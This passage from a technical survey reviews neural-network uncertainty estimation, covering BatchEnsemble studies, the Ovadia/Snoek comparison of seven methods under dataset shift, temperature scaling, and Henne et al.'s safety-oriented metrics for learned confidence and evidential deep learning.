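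A likely reason is that they tuned each member's spread as if that network would be used alone. The spread then corrects the network's overconfidence, and averaging over the members corrects it a second time. For SWAG ensembles of five or ten members on CIFAR-10, an intermediate spread beat both the plain ensemble and the fully tuned combination. Tuning all the members together may therefore recover some of the benefit. Part of SWAG's advantage also came from its averaged weights, which need no spread.

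Their advice depends on how much memory is available. Someone who can store only one or a few networks may gain from a lightweight addition such as last-layer Laplace. If there is room for more, adding networks is simpler and usually works better. SWAG needs so much memory for each member that a much larger plain ensemble would fit in the same space.

### BatchEnsemble: members that share their weights

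Wen, Tran and Ba proposed a way to avoid storing several complete networks in *BatchEnsemble* (2020). All members share one weight matrix W in each layer. Member i has two short lists of numbers, r with one entry per output and s with one per input, and it multiplies each shared weight by the matching pair:

weight of member i from input k to output j = Wⱼₖ · rⱼ · sₖ

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so four separate networks need 1,048,576 for that layer. BatchEnsemble needs the shared weights plus 1,024 numbers for each of the four members, or 266,240, which is 1.6% more than a single network needs. Each member multiplies the inputs by s, applies the shared matrix, and multiplies the outputs by r. The hardware can process all members together as one batch, which gives the method its name.

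The saving limits how the members can differ. A member can scale all the weights from one input or all the weights to one output, but it can't change a single weight alone. If the shared weights of a layer with two inputs and two outputs are all 1, no choice of r and s produces a member with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 2. Wen and colleagues still reported that the method improves accuracy and uncertainty estimates as ordinary ensembles do.

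Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) tested image classification with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In the table below, the corrupted images are corrupted at the highest strength, and the last column gives the AUROC for separating images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | NLL, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | NLL, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | AUROC |
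|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.237 | 0.034 | 2.545 | 0.323 | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.210 | 0.021 | 2.054 | 0.251 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.152 | 0.007 | 1.682 | 0.206 | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.230 | 0.032 | 2.357 | 0.308 | 0.888 |

BatchEnsemble stayed close to the single network throughout. On the corrupted images, the disagreement among its members was 0.008, compared with 0.176 for the deep ensemble. Zamyatin and colleagues then trained a small three-layer network on MNIST and found that BatchEnsemble's members had almost identical weights and predictions. Wen and colleagues had reported better results, but they used larger networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes through the data instead of 75. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of the reported gain to this larger scale, which made the base network stronger.

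Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, report that BatchEnsemble matches deep ensembles with far fewer parameters. They used tables and time series instead of images. Their regression tests used data on California housing and on diabetes patients. To create a shift, they trained without the rows that had the most extreme values of two important features, then tested on those rows.

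When the housing data was shifted, the root mean squared error rose from about 0.10 to 0.18 for both BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble, but to 0.54 for dropout and the single network. The deep ensemble had the best negative log-likelihood (NLL), and BatchEnsemble's was nearly as good. On the diabetes data, all methods had similar errors with and without the shift.

Under the housing shift, the variance among members rose from 0.001 to 0.073 in BatchEnsemble and to 0.386 in the deep ensemble. More disagreement was not necessarily better, because the deep ensemble's total predicted variance of 0.417 was far above its average squared error of about 0.03. The single network had the best calibration scores on this dataset, both with and without the shift.

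The studies differ in data, network design, task and kind of shift, so their results don't directly conflict. The type of network alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since BatchEnsemble's members also collapsed into near-copies in the small MNIST network, which had no image-specific layers. The amount an ensemble could gain may matter more. The deep ensemble was far ahead of a single network on CIFAR-10 but hardly ahead on the diabetes data, so BatchEnsemble had a much larger gap to close on CIFAR-10. Neither study repeated the other's experiments, and Zamyatin and colleagues list regression and other network designs as open questions. Anyone who uses BatchEnsemble on a new problem can check whether its members disagree with little extra computation, because the method already produces every member's prediction.

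## Snoek et al.: seven ways of estimating uncertainty under growing shift

The inventors of dropout, variational and ensemble methods usually compared their own method with one or two others. Ovadia and colleagues tested seven methods on the same data and, as far as possible, with the same networks, making the test data less and less like the training data. They knew of no earlier large comparison of this kind. The study is cited as both Ovadia et al. and Snoek et al. because the conference proceedings list Yaniv Ovadia first and Jasper Snoek last, while the bibliographic database dblp lists Snoek first.

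Accuracy was bound to fall as the shift grew, but it was unclear whether confidence would fall with it. If it did, a user could tell from the class probabilities alone that the model had become unreliable. With an ideal method, ECE would stay the same at every strength of shift.

### The methods

The seven methods were:

- a plain network, with its softmax output taken at face value
- the same network with temperature scaling, fitted on ordinary validation data
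- Monte Carlo dropout
- a deep ensemble of ten networks
- SVI (stochastic variational inference), which learns a mean and a spread for each weight
- last-layer SVI, which does this for the last layer only
- last-layer dropout, which switches off units only just before the last layer

Ovadia and colleagues left out methods that add a separate detector for OOD inputs, since some train on examples of such inputs and would have had an unfair advantage. They tried Gaussian processes, which put a probability distribution over functions, but these were hard to train on the largest datasets. As a last layer on CIFAR-10, a Gaussian process did no better than the other two last-layer methods.

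Ovadia and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate and the dropout rate by log-likelihood on held-out data, except on ImageNet, where they did no such tuning. SVI needed far more work than the other methods. To get it running on CIFAR-10, they gave a distribution to only one layer in each block of the network, removed batch normalisation (a standard component), changed the activation function and tuned the starting values carefully. The SVI results on CIFAR-10 therefore come from a somewhat different network. They report no SVI results for ImageNet or the text data, and say the method was difficult to get working on either.

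### The data and the shifts

| Data | Network | Shifted inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet | Rotated or moved sideways | Not-MNIST, pictures of letters |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 20-layer ResNet | 16 corruptions at 5 strengths | House numbers (SVHN) |
| ImageNet photographs | 50-layer ResNet | The same corruptions | None |
| Newsgroup posts | LSTM, which reads a text word by word | Posts from ten other newsgroups | Sentences from a general text collection |
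| Criteo online advertising | Three hidden layers | Randomly replaced categories | None |
| Bacterial DNA | Convolutional network | None | 60 unknown classes of bacteria |

The corrupted photographs come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), for which Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that produce 15 kinds of damage in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital processing). They applied each kind at five strengths to ImageNet's validation images. Many of the corruptions imitate physical effects, such as the shot noise that arises because light arrives in discrete particles, or the frost that forms when ice crystals coat a lens. Where they could, they varied the damage between images, so the fog, for example, is different in each photograph.

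Researchers are supposed to test on these images and never train on them. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for choosing settings, so that researchers would not need to tune models on the test images. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 corruption types, including Gaussian blur from the extra set, which gave them 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's score for the benchmark uses only classification errors. It divides a network's error on the damaged images by that of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and averages over the corruptions. The 50-layer ResNet scored 76.7%, a clear improvement on AlexNet's 100%. But on a second score, which counts only the errors that the damage added, it got 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. Newer networks made fewer mistakes on damaged images mainly because they made fewer mistakes on all images. Ovadia and colleagues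 also evaluated class probabilities.

The advertising data had 37 million examples, each with 13 numbers and 26 categories, and the task was to predict whether a user would click. Snoek et al. created the shift by replacing each category with a random one at a set probability, which they could raise in steps. This roughly imitates old categories disappearing and new ones coming into use.

The newsgroup experiment fits the usual distinction between shifted and OOD inputs less well. Ovadia and colleagues trained the network on ten of the 20 newsgroups and call posts from the other ten "shifted". None of the network's labels is right for these posts, so they are also OOD inputs, though closer to the training data than the general sentences are.

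### What the scores were

The paper's appendix gives quartiles of each score over all the shifted versions of a dataset. These are the medians:

| Method | CIFAR-10 Brier | CIFAR-10 ECE | ImageNet Brier | ImageNet ECE | Criteo Brier | Criteo ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 | 0.385 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.113 |
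| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.366 | 0.100 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 | 0.373 | 0.085 |
| SVI | 0.363 | 0.064 | – | – | 0.512 | 0.254 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 0.136 | 0.723 | 0.071 | 0.379 | 0.100 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.431 | 0.135 | 0.766 | 0.106 | 0.396 | 0.127 |

The paper contains two errors that can mislead readers who look up these numbers. The printed formula for the Brier score divides by the number of classes, but the tables must use the undivided sum, because with ImageNet's 1,000 classes the divided score could never exceed 0.002, and the plain network's median is 0.733. In the NLL table for CIFAR-10, the labels for the 25th and 75th percentiles are swapped, so the plain network is listed at 2.356 for the 25th and 0.578 for the 75th. The median, 1.120, is unaffected.

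The ensemble had the lowest median Brier score and NLL on all three datasets. Its lead in calibration was largest on the most heavily damaged images. On CIFAR-10, the upper quartile of ECE across the damaged test sets was 0.110 for the ensemble, 0.174 for dropout, 0.180 with temperature scaling and 0.288 for the plain network. The methods scored similarly on undamaged and lightly damaged images.

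Ideally, ECE would stay constant under shift, but no method achieved this. Even the ensemble's ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.031 at the lower quartile and 0.110 at the upper. Good scores on the ordinary test set were also a poor guide to scores under shift.

These quartiles describe variation between corruptions, but not between random seeds. Zamyatin and colleagues reran the comparison on CIFAR-10 and trained every method five times, using a different ResNet and ensembles of four. On the strongest corruptions, the methods had similar accuracy, at 57.5% for the ensemble, 57.8% for dropout and 55.8% for a single network. But the ensemble had the lowest ECE and the single network the highest, and the 95% confidence intervals of the three did not overlap. The calibration ranking under heavy corruption therefore looks reliable, as does the finding that an ensemble's confidence can still be about 20 points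 off.

For the text and DNA tasks, Ovadia and colleagues mixed familiar and OOD inputs, kept the predictions above a confidence threshold, and counted every OOD input that passed as an error. They reported the results in graphs. Ensembles clearly did best on both tasks. On the newsgroup posts, only the ensemble consistently had higher entropy for unfamiliar newsgroups than for familiar ones, while temperature scaling hardly raised entropy for the unfamiliar ones. The DNA task was much harder, and even with the ensemble, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right.

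The two last-layer methods were the most disappointing. Ovadia and colleagues report that both did worse than the plain network on the damaged photographs, the house numbers and the text. However, last-layer dropout had a slightly better median Brier score than the plain network on all three datasets in the table, though its median ECE was worse on CIFAR-10. One would expect this kind of weakness in methods that treat the features from all earlier layers as certain, because blurring a photograph disturbs those features first.

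### Where the ensemble did not win

SVI ranked first on MNIST. It had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on ordinary digits, but by far the best Brier score once the digits were strongly rotated or displaced. It was generally less confident, and its high-confidence predictions were right more often than those of any other method. When shown letters instead of digits, most of the other methods still made predictions with high confidence. The methods ranked differently on every other dataset, and Ovadia and colleagues warn against generalising from MNIST. Many early claims for Bayesian neural networks relied on MNIST, so this warning applies to much of the earlier evidence.

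On CIFAR-10, dropout had a slightly lower median ECE than the ensemble, 0.034 against 0.037. The gap was wider at the lower quartile, 0.021 against 0.031, but the ensemble had the lower ECE at the upper quartile. This is plausibly because averaging ten networks lowers their confidence on all images, which makes the ensemble a little underconfident on lightly damaged images but better calibrated on badly damaged ones. The ensemble had the better Brier score at all three quartiles, so dropout's advantage was limited to calibration under mild and moderate damage.

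On ImageNet, dropout's results depend on the score. Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling and the last-layer methods on photographs. In their table this holds for ECE, but dropout had a worse median Brier score than the plain network (0.754 against 0.733) and a worse NLL (3.046 against 2.912). A method that is better calibrated but has a worse Brier score must be separating the classes less well. The lack of tuning on ImageNet may have contributed, because a dropout rate too high for the network lowers accuracy.

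The advertising data are the most complicated exception. The ensemble had the best Brier score over most of the range, but dropout overtook it once more than 60% of the categories were random. Ovadia and colleagues split the Brier score into its parts and found that the ensemble's reliability stayed better than that of the other methods for most of the range, but its resolution, the ability to tell likely clicks from unlikely ones, fell fastest. The ensemble never stood out on ECE, and its median of 0.100 was no better than the plain network's 0.097.

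Users clicked on about a quarter of the advertisements, so assigning that probability to every advertisement would give a Brier score of about 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.38. The plain network's median score was no better than this, and at the upper quartile dropout (0.393) and the ensemble (0.395) were both worse. Where dropout overtook the ensemble, neither method's probabilities were worth using without correction, although their ranking of the advertisements may still have had some value.

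SVI failed altogether on this dataset. Its Brier score was 0.512 at all three quartiles, and its ECE 0.254, so the shift had no effect. A model that always predicts "no click" with near certainty would get almost exactly these scores, since it would be wrong about a quarter of the time and each error would have a Brier score of about 2.

### Why temperature scaling fails under shift

Temperature scaling fits one number, T, to correct the overconfidence a network shows on validation data. It cannot detect whether the data have since changed.

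In the earlier example, a T of about 2.6 corrected a network that had a confidence of 0.9 but was right only 70% of the time. Suppose the input images are now blurred and accuracy falls to 55%, but the network produces the same logits. Temperature scaling still gives a confidence of 0.7, which is 0.15 too high. Without it the gap would be 0.35, so the old T still helps, but the remaining gap grows with the blur. Closing the gap at 55% accuracy would take a T of about 11, which would make the network's confidence far too low on sharp images.

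*Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) explains the failure by noting that shifted test sets are usually harder than the validation set, and that the best correction for easy data is not the best one for hard data. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) points out a limitation unrelated to shift. A single T lowers confidence on every input in the same way, but the gap between confidence and accuracy varies from input to input, and the network is overconfident on a small number of them. The paper proposes predicting a separate T for each input.

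An ensemble can adjust its confidence without being refitted. If five networks each give a label probability 0.9 on a sharp image, their average is 0.9. If blur makes two of them switch to the other class with the same confidence, the average drops to (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) / 5, or 0.58. This adjustment depends on the input and requires no labelled examples of blur. It is incomplete because the networks often make the same mistake, and the ensemble's ECE still rises.

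In the published medians for shifted data, temperature scaling did worse than the plain network only on the advertising data, although Jasper Snoek and Zachary Nado, two of the researchers, wrote in a January 2020 blog post that it often made things worse. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it improved on the plain network's Brier score, NLL and ECE, and it had the highest entropy of all the methods on house numbers. In most of the image results, however, it lost much of its benefit as the damage to the images grew, and it fell behind the ensemble.

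The advertising result needs a different explanation, because temperature scaling raised the median NLL there from 0.788 to 0.829. Predicting the base rate for every advertisement would have scored about 0.57, so the plain network was probably already overconfident under shift. A T above 1 would have reduced that overconfidence, so the fitted T was probably below 1. That would mean the network was slightly underconfident on the validation data, and that scaling sharpened its probabilities and made it more overconfident under shift.

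Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) later found a partial remedy that keeps the method simple. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, they trained 420 models on eight image tasks and tried adding a small set of unrelated texture photographs to the data used to fit the correction. For single networks, this was the most effective way to improve calibration under shift, whichever correction method they used. But improving calibration under shift often worsened it on ordinary data, as the example with the blurred images would suggest. Some newer corrections designed for shift were not necessarily much better than the simple ones. For ensembles, they recommend correcting each network before averaging and leaving out the texture photographs.

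### Is it only the extra capacity?

Ten networks have ten times as many weights as one, so the ensemble might have done better only because it was larger. Ovadia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters in each layer of the plain network and the dropout network. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and heavy damage. They took this as a sign that size alone does not explain the ensemble's advantage.

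The control is weaker than it may sound. The weights in a convolutional layer connect every input filter to every output filter, so doubling both gives about four times as many weights, well short of ten. The control also covered only one network design on one dataset. Abe and colleagues later did find single networks that matched ensembles of four, both on CIFAR-10 and under shift. In one pair, an ensemble of the older VGG-11 and a single wide ResNet both had Brier scores of about 0.093 on ordinary images and 0.48 on a shifted set.

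The two results are compatible, because Abe and colleagues looked for a single network that performed as well as the ensemble, whereas Ovadia and colleagues only widened a given network. A different large network may still match the ensemble even if widening that one does not help. The control does rule out the idea that any increase in size would have brought the ensemble's benefits.

### Why five networks are nearly enough

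Ovadia and colleagues varied the size of the ensemble up to 50 networks and found that five gave most of the improvement. For the Brier score, a short calculation shows why. Let B be the score of an ensemble of infinitely many networks, and let V be the variance of a single network's probabilities around that infinite average, summed over the classes. Averaging M independently trained networks divides the variance by M, so the expected score is

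expected Brier score = B + V/M

A single network has an expected score of B + V. Five networks remove 80% of the avoidable part V, ten remove 90% and fifty remove 98%. The formula holds under any amount of shift, although V changes with the data.

If we treat the CIFAR-10 medians as averages, we can roughly estimate V and B. Going from one network to ten lowered the Brier score from 0.425 to 0.299, which implies a V of 0.14 and a B of 0.285. Five networks would then score about 0.313 and fifty about 0.288. Going from five networks to ten would therefore lower the score by 0.014, while adding another forty would lower it by only 0.011.

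Dropout and SVI followed the same pattern, with little improvement beyond five samples. The number of samples made almost no difference for the last-layer methods. This suggests that their V in the formula is tiny, because the samples share every layer but the last and so make nearly the same predictions.

### What each method costs

Ovadia and colleagues also tabulated the computational resources each method needs. In the table, m is the amount needed for the whole network, d is the amount needed for its last layer, and k is the number of networks or samples. The two right-hand columns give an example in which k is 10, m is 1 and d is 0.005.

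| Method | Computation per prediction | Storage | Example: computation | Example: storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | m | m | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | m | m | 1 | 1 |
| Last-layer dropout | m + d(k − 1) | m | 1.045 | 1 |
| Last-layer SVI | m + d(k − 1) | m + d | 1.045 | 1.005 |
| Dropout | mk | m | 10 | 1 |
| SVI | mk | 2m | 10 | 2 |
| Ensemble | mk | mk | 10 | 10 |

Temperature scaling also needs one pass through the validation data to fit T, but that happens only once.

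The methods that needed the least computation at prediction time mostly performed worst under shift. Dropout is a compromise, since it needs no more storage than a plain network and came second to the ensemble on CIFAR-10. But on the photographs and the advertising data, dropout and SVI used nearly 13 times as much computation as the ensemble, because they averaged 128 samples for each prediction while the ensemble averaged ten networks. Most of that computation was probably unnecessary, since the samples after the fifth contributed so little. The ensemble also requires training ten networks instead of one, but using five would halve that work.

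### How far the results reach

The shifts were mostly artificial. A program added the fog and frost and replaced advertising categories at random. Roschewitz and colleagues note that most studies of calibration under shift still rely on such corruptions alone, even though the findings do not always hold for real changes, such as a new scanner in a hospital. The medians also give equal weight to every corruption at every strength. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average over corruptions weighted by how often each occurs in the world, and nobody knows those frequencies for a given camera. Different weights could change the size of the gaps between methods and, on CIFAR-10, whether dropout or the ensemble has the lower ECE.

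The networks date from 2019 or earlier and were trained only on clean photographs, sometimes flipped or cropped. Today's image models are often trained on huge web collections. According to *LAION-C* (2025), these collections already contain blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so most of the ImageNet corruptions no longer lie outside the training data. High scores on the old benchmark may therefore reflect training on similar images. The paper proposes six new distortions designed to fall outside even these collections.

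Newer networks can be underconfident rather than overconfident. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, older designs became worse calibrated as the corruption grew, as in 2019, but the underconfident newer ones did not. The finding that calibration always worsens with shift therefore applies only to older networks that were overconfident from the start.

Ovadia and colleagues released their code and all their models' predictions so that others could add methods. Google Research's *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* describes a successor that merges this benchmark with others and covers 19 methods, including BatchEnsemble, on nine datasets.

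The 2019 comparison includes no decision trees, forests or boosted trees. People often prefer such models for tabular data like the advertising dataset, where the networks' probabilities did worse than a constant forecast under heavy shift. The benchmark did not test whether trees would have handled the scrambled categories better.

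## Henne et al.: how often a confident model is wrong

Developers of self-driving cars need to know how often a car will act on a wrong prediction, which neither the Brier score nor ECE measures directly. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020) measured this for five methods of estimating uncertainty in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*. All the study's results come from ordinary held-out test images, although other writers sometimes describe it as a test under dataset shift.

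The researchers, who worked at the German institute Fraunhofer IKS, had in mind a system in which a neural network interprets the camera images as long as its confidence stays above a threshold. When confidence drops below it, a supervising program switches to a simpler, verified fallback, which might stop the car on the hard shoulder. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a fixed object with low confidence, the fallback can still prevent a collision, but the same mistake with high confidence would not trigger the fallback and could kill someone. Arnez and colleagues call such monitoring common practice, since nobody can test a network in every condition that a car may meet.

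### Two rates from four outcomes

With a threshold, each prediction is either right or wrong and either confident or not. Henne and colleagues built two rates from these four outcomes:

remaining error rate = confident and wrong / all inputs

remaining accuracy rate = confident and right / all inputs

The remaining error rate should be as low as possible. A network that is never confident would bring it to zero, but the car would then always be in its fallback mode, so the remaining accuracy rate has to stay high too.

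Henne and colleagues report that the remaining error rate on CIFAR-10 can fall from almost 12% to 2% if a remaining accuracy rate of 75% is acceptable. These figures are presumably for the deep ensemble, which had the best results. For 1,000 images, they work out roughly as follows.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, so the system uses the answer | 750 | 20 | 770 |
| Not confident, so the fallback takes over | 130 | 100 | 230 |
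| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The threshold removes 100 of the 120 errors, but 130 of the 230 images it sends to the fallback were already labelled correctly. Sending 230 images to the fallback at random would have left about 92 errors instead of 20. A perfect uncertainty estimate would have sent only the 120 mislabelled images to the fallback.

Both rates are fractions of all inputs, so the error rate among the answers the system uses is slightly higher than the remaining error rate, at 20/770, or 2.6%.

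Each threshold gives one pair of rates, and plotting these pairs for many thresholds gives each method a curve. If we could try every possible threshold, the curve would depend only on how the confidences rank the predictions, as the AUC does.

Calibration still matters for choosing the threshold. Suppose a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as switching to the fallback. If the fallback has a loss of 1, using an answer that is right with probability c has an expected loss of 50(1 − c), so the system should use the answer only if c is above 0.98. If the confidence isn't calibrated, someone has to find the right threshold from labelled data.

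### Learned confidence

Besides softmax, dropout and ensembles, Henne and colleagues tested two methods that need only one pass through the network per prediction, which suits the limited computers in cars. One is learned confidence, which DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, compare to an exam where students can ask for hints but lose a few points for each. Students who want the best mark ask for hints only on questions they are unsure about, so their requests show where they are uncertain.

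The network gets an extra branch that outputs a number c between 0 and 1. During training, the algorithm mixes the network's class probabilities p with the true label y, encoded as for the Brier score:

p′ = c · p + (1 − c) · y

A low c brings in more of the true label, which lowers the ordinary loss. A second loss sets the price of this help:

task loss = −log(p′ for the true label)

confidence loss = −log c

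total loss = task loss + λ · confidence loss

Suppose λ is 0.5. If the network gives the true label a probability of 0.9, the total loss is 0.11 with c = 1 and 0.40 with c = 0.5, so the hint raises the loss. If the network gives the true label only 0.2, the loss is 1.61 with c = 1 and 0.86 with c = 0.5, so the hint lowers it. After training, there are no true labels or hints. The branch estimates c from the input alone, and c serves as the confidence.

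However, c is not the probability that the answer is right. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives the best value of c for a training example whose true label has probability p:

c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p)), or 1 if this exceeds 1

For p = 0.5, the best c is 0.67 when λ is 0.5 and 0.18 when λ is 0.1. The same prediction can therefore get a high or a low confidence, depending on how heavily the loss penalizes hints.

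DeVries and Taylor adjust λ, the weight on the confidence loss, during training because the confidence c often drifted to 1 for every input when λ was fixed. They set a budget β and raise or lower λ to keep the average confidence loss near it. A budget of 0.3 corresponds to a typical c of about e^(−0.3), or 0.74, and a budget of 1.0 to about 0.37, however accurate the network is. They found that varying the budget within this range made little difference to OOD detection. This would be expected if the budget mostly moves all the confidences together, since detection depends on their ranking. Results at a fixed confidence threshold, such as 0.8, would be much more sensitive to the budget.

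DeVries and Taylor also had to limit the hints to half of the examples in each batch, because otherwise the network could rely on hints instead of learning the difficult cases. They had to alter the training images heavily as well, so that the network kept making mistakes the confidence branch could learn from.

### Evidential deep learning

The other single-pass method replaces the softmax function. In the version by Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, the network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ for each class, which can be zero but not negative. With K classes, these amounts give the class probabilities and a separate uncertainty u:

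S = e₁ + … + e_K + K

pₖ = (eₖ + 1) / S

u = K / S

The same amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities. Its average is the set of pₖ above, and it narrows as the total evidence grows. Here are three cases with ten classes.

| Evidence | S | Highest class probability | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 90 for one class | 100 | 0.91 | 0.1 |
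| 45 for each of two classes | 100 | 0.46 | 0.1 |

The first case is meant to represent an image of an unfamiliar kind, and the last an ambiguous image of a familiar kind. In the earlier distinction, u stands for the epistemic uncertainty.

The formula for pₖ is the Laplace correction from decision trees, with evidence in place of counts. Unlike a leaf's counts, which are numbers of training examples, the evidence is an output of the network, and its size depends on the loss used to train it.

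Sensoy and colleagues chose a loss that adds the variance of the Dirichlet distribution to the Brier score:

loss = Σₖ [(yₖ − pₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (S + 1)]

In the ten-class example, the loss is 0.01 with 90 units of evidence for the right class, 0.98 with no evidence, and 1.81 with 90 units for a wrong class. So when the network can't classify an image correctly, its loss is lower if it gives no evidence than if it gives a lot of evidence for a wrong class. An additional penalty pushes the evidence for wrong classes towards zero. Sensoy and colleagues phase it in over the first ten passes through the data, because a full penalty from the start could make the network settle on giving no evidence for images that it might later learn to classify.

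In their experiments, the method matched a deep ensemble's 99.3% accuracy on MNIST. Its predictions had higher entropy than those of dropout, ensembles and several variational methods, both for pictures of letters and for photographs from five CIFAR-10 classes left out of training.

### Objections to evidential uncertainty

In 2022, Bengs and colleagues objected that evidential uncertainty does not vanish even with unlimited data, much as Osband had objected to dropout. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out why for a wide class of evidential methods. The losses they studied balance the fit to the labels against a penalty, weighted by w, that pulls the Dirichlet distribution towards the state of no evidence. They proved that ideal training leads to a target distribution that doesn't depend on the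 number of training examples.

For several common losses, the target evidence for class k is qₖ/w, where qₖ is the true probability of that class for the given input and w is a weight. Because the qₖ sum to one, the total evidence is 1/w for every input of the kind found in the training data. With ten classes and a weight of 1/90, every such input gets 90 units of evidence and a u of 0.1, however many images the training set has. Setting w to 1/40 instead gives a u of 0.2.

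The original loss uses squared error, and its target is different and has no simple formula. Shen and colleagues' theorem also covers this loss, but in a version that penalises all the evidence, whereas Sensoy and colleagues exempt the evidence for the true label. With that exemption, adding evidence for an unambiguous label keeps lowering the loss, so the total evidence seems to depend on how long training runs, which doesn't measure the amount of data either.

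Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, found related problems with identifiability (whether the loss determines a single answer) and convergence. They describe the resulting epistemic uncertainty as relative rather than absolute. A u of 0.1 may indicate less uncertainty than a u of 0.3 from the same network, but neither number means much by itself.

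Researchers who use evidential learning usually accept the theoretical criticism but still find the method useful in practice. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses it to model users' clicks, cites a proof that the best distribution under evidential losses collapses to a single point. This is consistent with Shen and colleagues' result, since the total evidence 1/w grows without limit as the penalty's weight goes to zero. To prevent the collapse, the paper uses a penalty that rewards spread and stops training early. It treats the resulting distribution as a useful heuristic rather than an exact measure of uncertainty.

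Shen and colleagues also explain why evidential methods can do well in experiments. Their theorem applies to inputs like those in the training data, but most of the successes are in OOD detection. That task only requires a model to assign less evidence to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. They regard the methods as OOD detectors that work despite poor uncertainty estimates. To improve the estimates, they train several models on random resamples of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the models' spread. This spread does come from limited data, but the training takes more computation.

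A separate problem is that an evidential network can't learn from a training example for which it outputs no evidence, as *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) shows. For example, if the last step of the network turns every negative number into zero, small changes to the weights can leave the output at zero, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. The paper reports that evidential networks match ordinary ones on fairly simple problems but fall well behind on large datasets with more complex features. It proposes an extra term in the loss that encourages positive evidence, and *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) continues work on regularised versions. Better training doesn't answer Shen and colleagues' objection, which applies even to a perfectly trained network.

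### What Henne and colleagues found

Henne and colleagues trained a simple six-layer network and VGG16, a much larger standard design, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The two networks had similar accuracy, so they based most of their comparison on the small one, which is closer to what a car's computer could run. They used ensembles of seven networks, though five already gave good results and more than seven brought no further improvement. For dropout they used 100 passes. It needed 10 to 20 for good results and still improved slightly at 100.

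Deep ensembles had the best curves on all three datasets. On MNIST, they could reduce the remaining error rate from 0.3% to below 0.1% with only a small loss of right answers. Dropout could reduce it further, but only by giving up almost 4% of accuracy, which on the standard test set of 10,000 digits means losing nearly 400 right answers to avoid a few more errors. Henne and colleagues warn that the differences on MNIST often amount to only a handful of images.

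Learned confidence ranked a strong second on CIFAR-10, and evidential learning did almost as well as dropout. On the traffic signs, learned confidence, dropout and plain softmax were close together behind the ensemble. Softmax did better than Henne and colleagues had expected. They attribute this to the small network, in line with Guo and colleagues' finding that small networks tend to be better calibrated. On CIFAR-10, the softmax confidence of the larger VGG16 was clearly worse calibrated and less useful for removing errors, which supports this explanation.

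The softmax curve for traffic signs also ended earlier than the others, so none of the thresholds tried brought its error rate as low as theirs. This is probably because Henne and colleagues tried thresholds in steps of 0.005. Any wrong answer with a confidence above 0.995 would pass even the highest threshold, and overconfident networks produce many such answers. Finer steps near 1 might have extended the curve.

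On CIFAR-10, the ensemble was also the best calibrated. Softmax was overconfident, while learned confidence and evidential learning were strongly underconfident and often gave low values to right answers. Poor calibration is unsurprising for learned confidence, because the budget partly determines the scale of c. Low values aren't safer in themselves, because the user can move the threshold. A method that gives 0.4 where another gives 0.8 leads to the same decisions if its threshold is half as high. A white paper from Fraunhofer IKS nevertheless calls the underconfidence beneficial to safety, though harmful to performance.

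The two single-pass methods did have a practical advantage, because they gave low confidence to the great majority of wrong answers. Their confidence values also covered the whole range from 0 to 1, which left many usable thresholds. Softmax, dropout and ensembles gave hardly any predictions a confidence below 0.3, and their best thresholds were near 0.8. With ten classes, the highest class probability cannot be below 0.1, so part of this difference comes from how the methods define confidence.

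### How far the comparison can be trusted

Henne and colleagues ran learned confidence on VGG16, because it worked considerably better there, and the other methods on the six-layer network. The white paper describes the curves as those of the six-layer network and doesn't mention the exception. The larger network didn't help softmax, so size alone probably doesn't explain why learned confidence came second, but we can't tell how it would have ranked on the smaller network. One pass through VGG16 also takes much more computation than one pass through the six-layer network, which weakens the case for choosing learned confidence to save computation.

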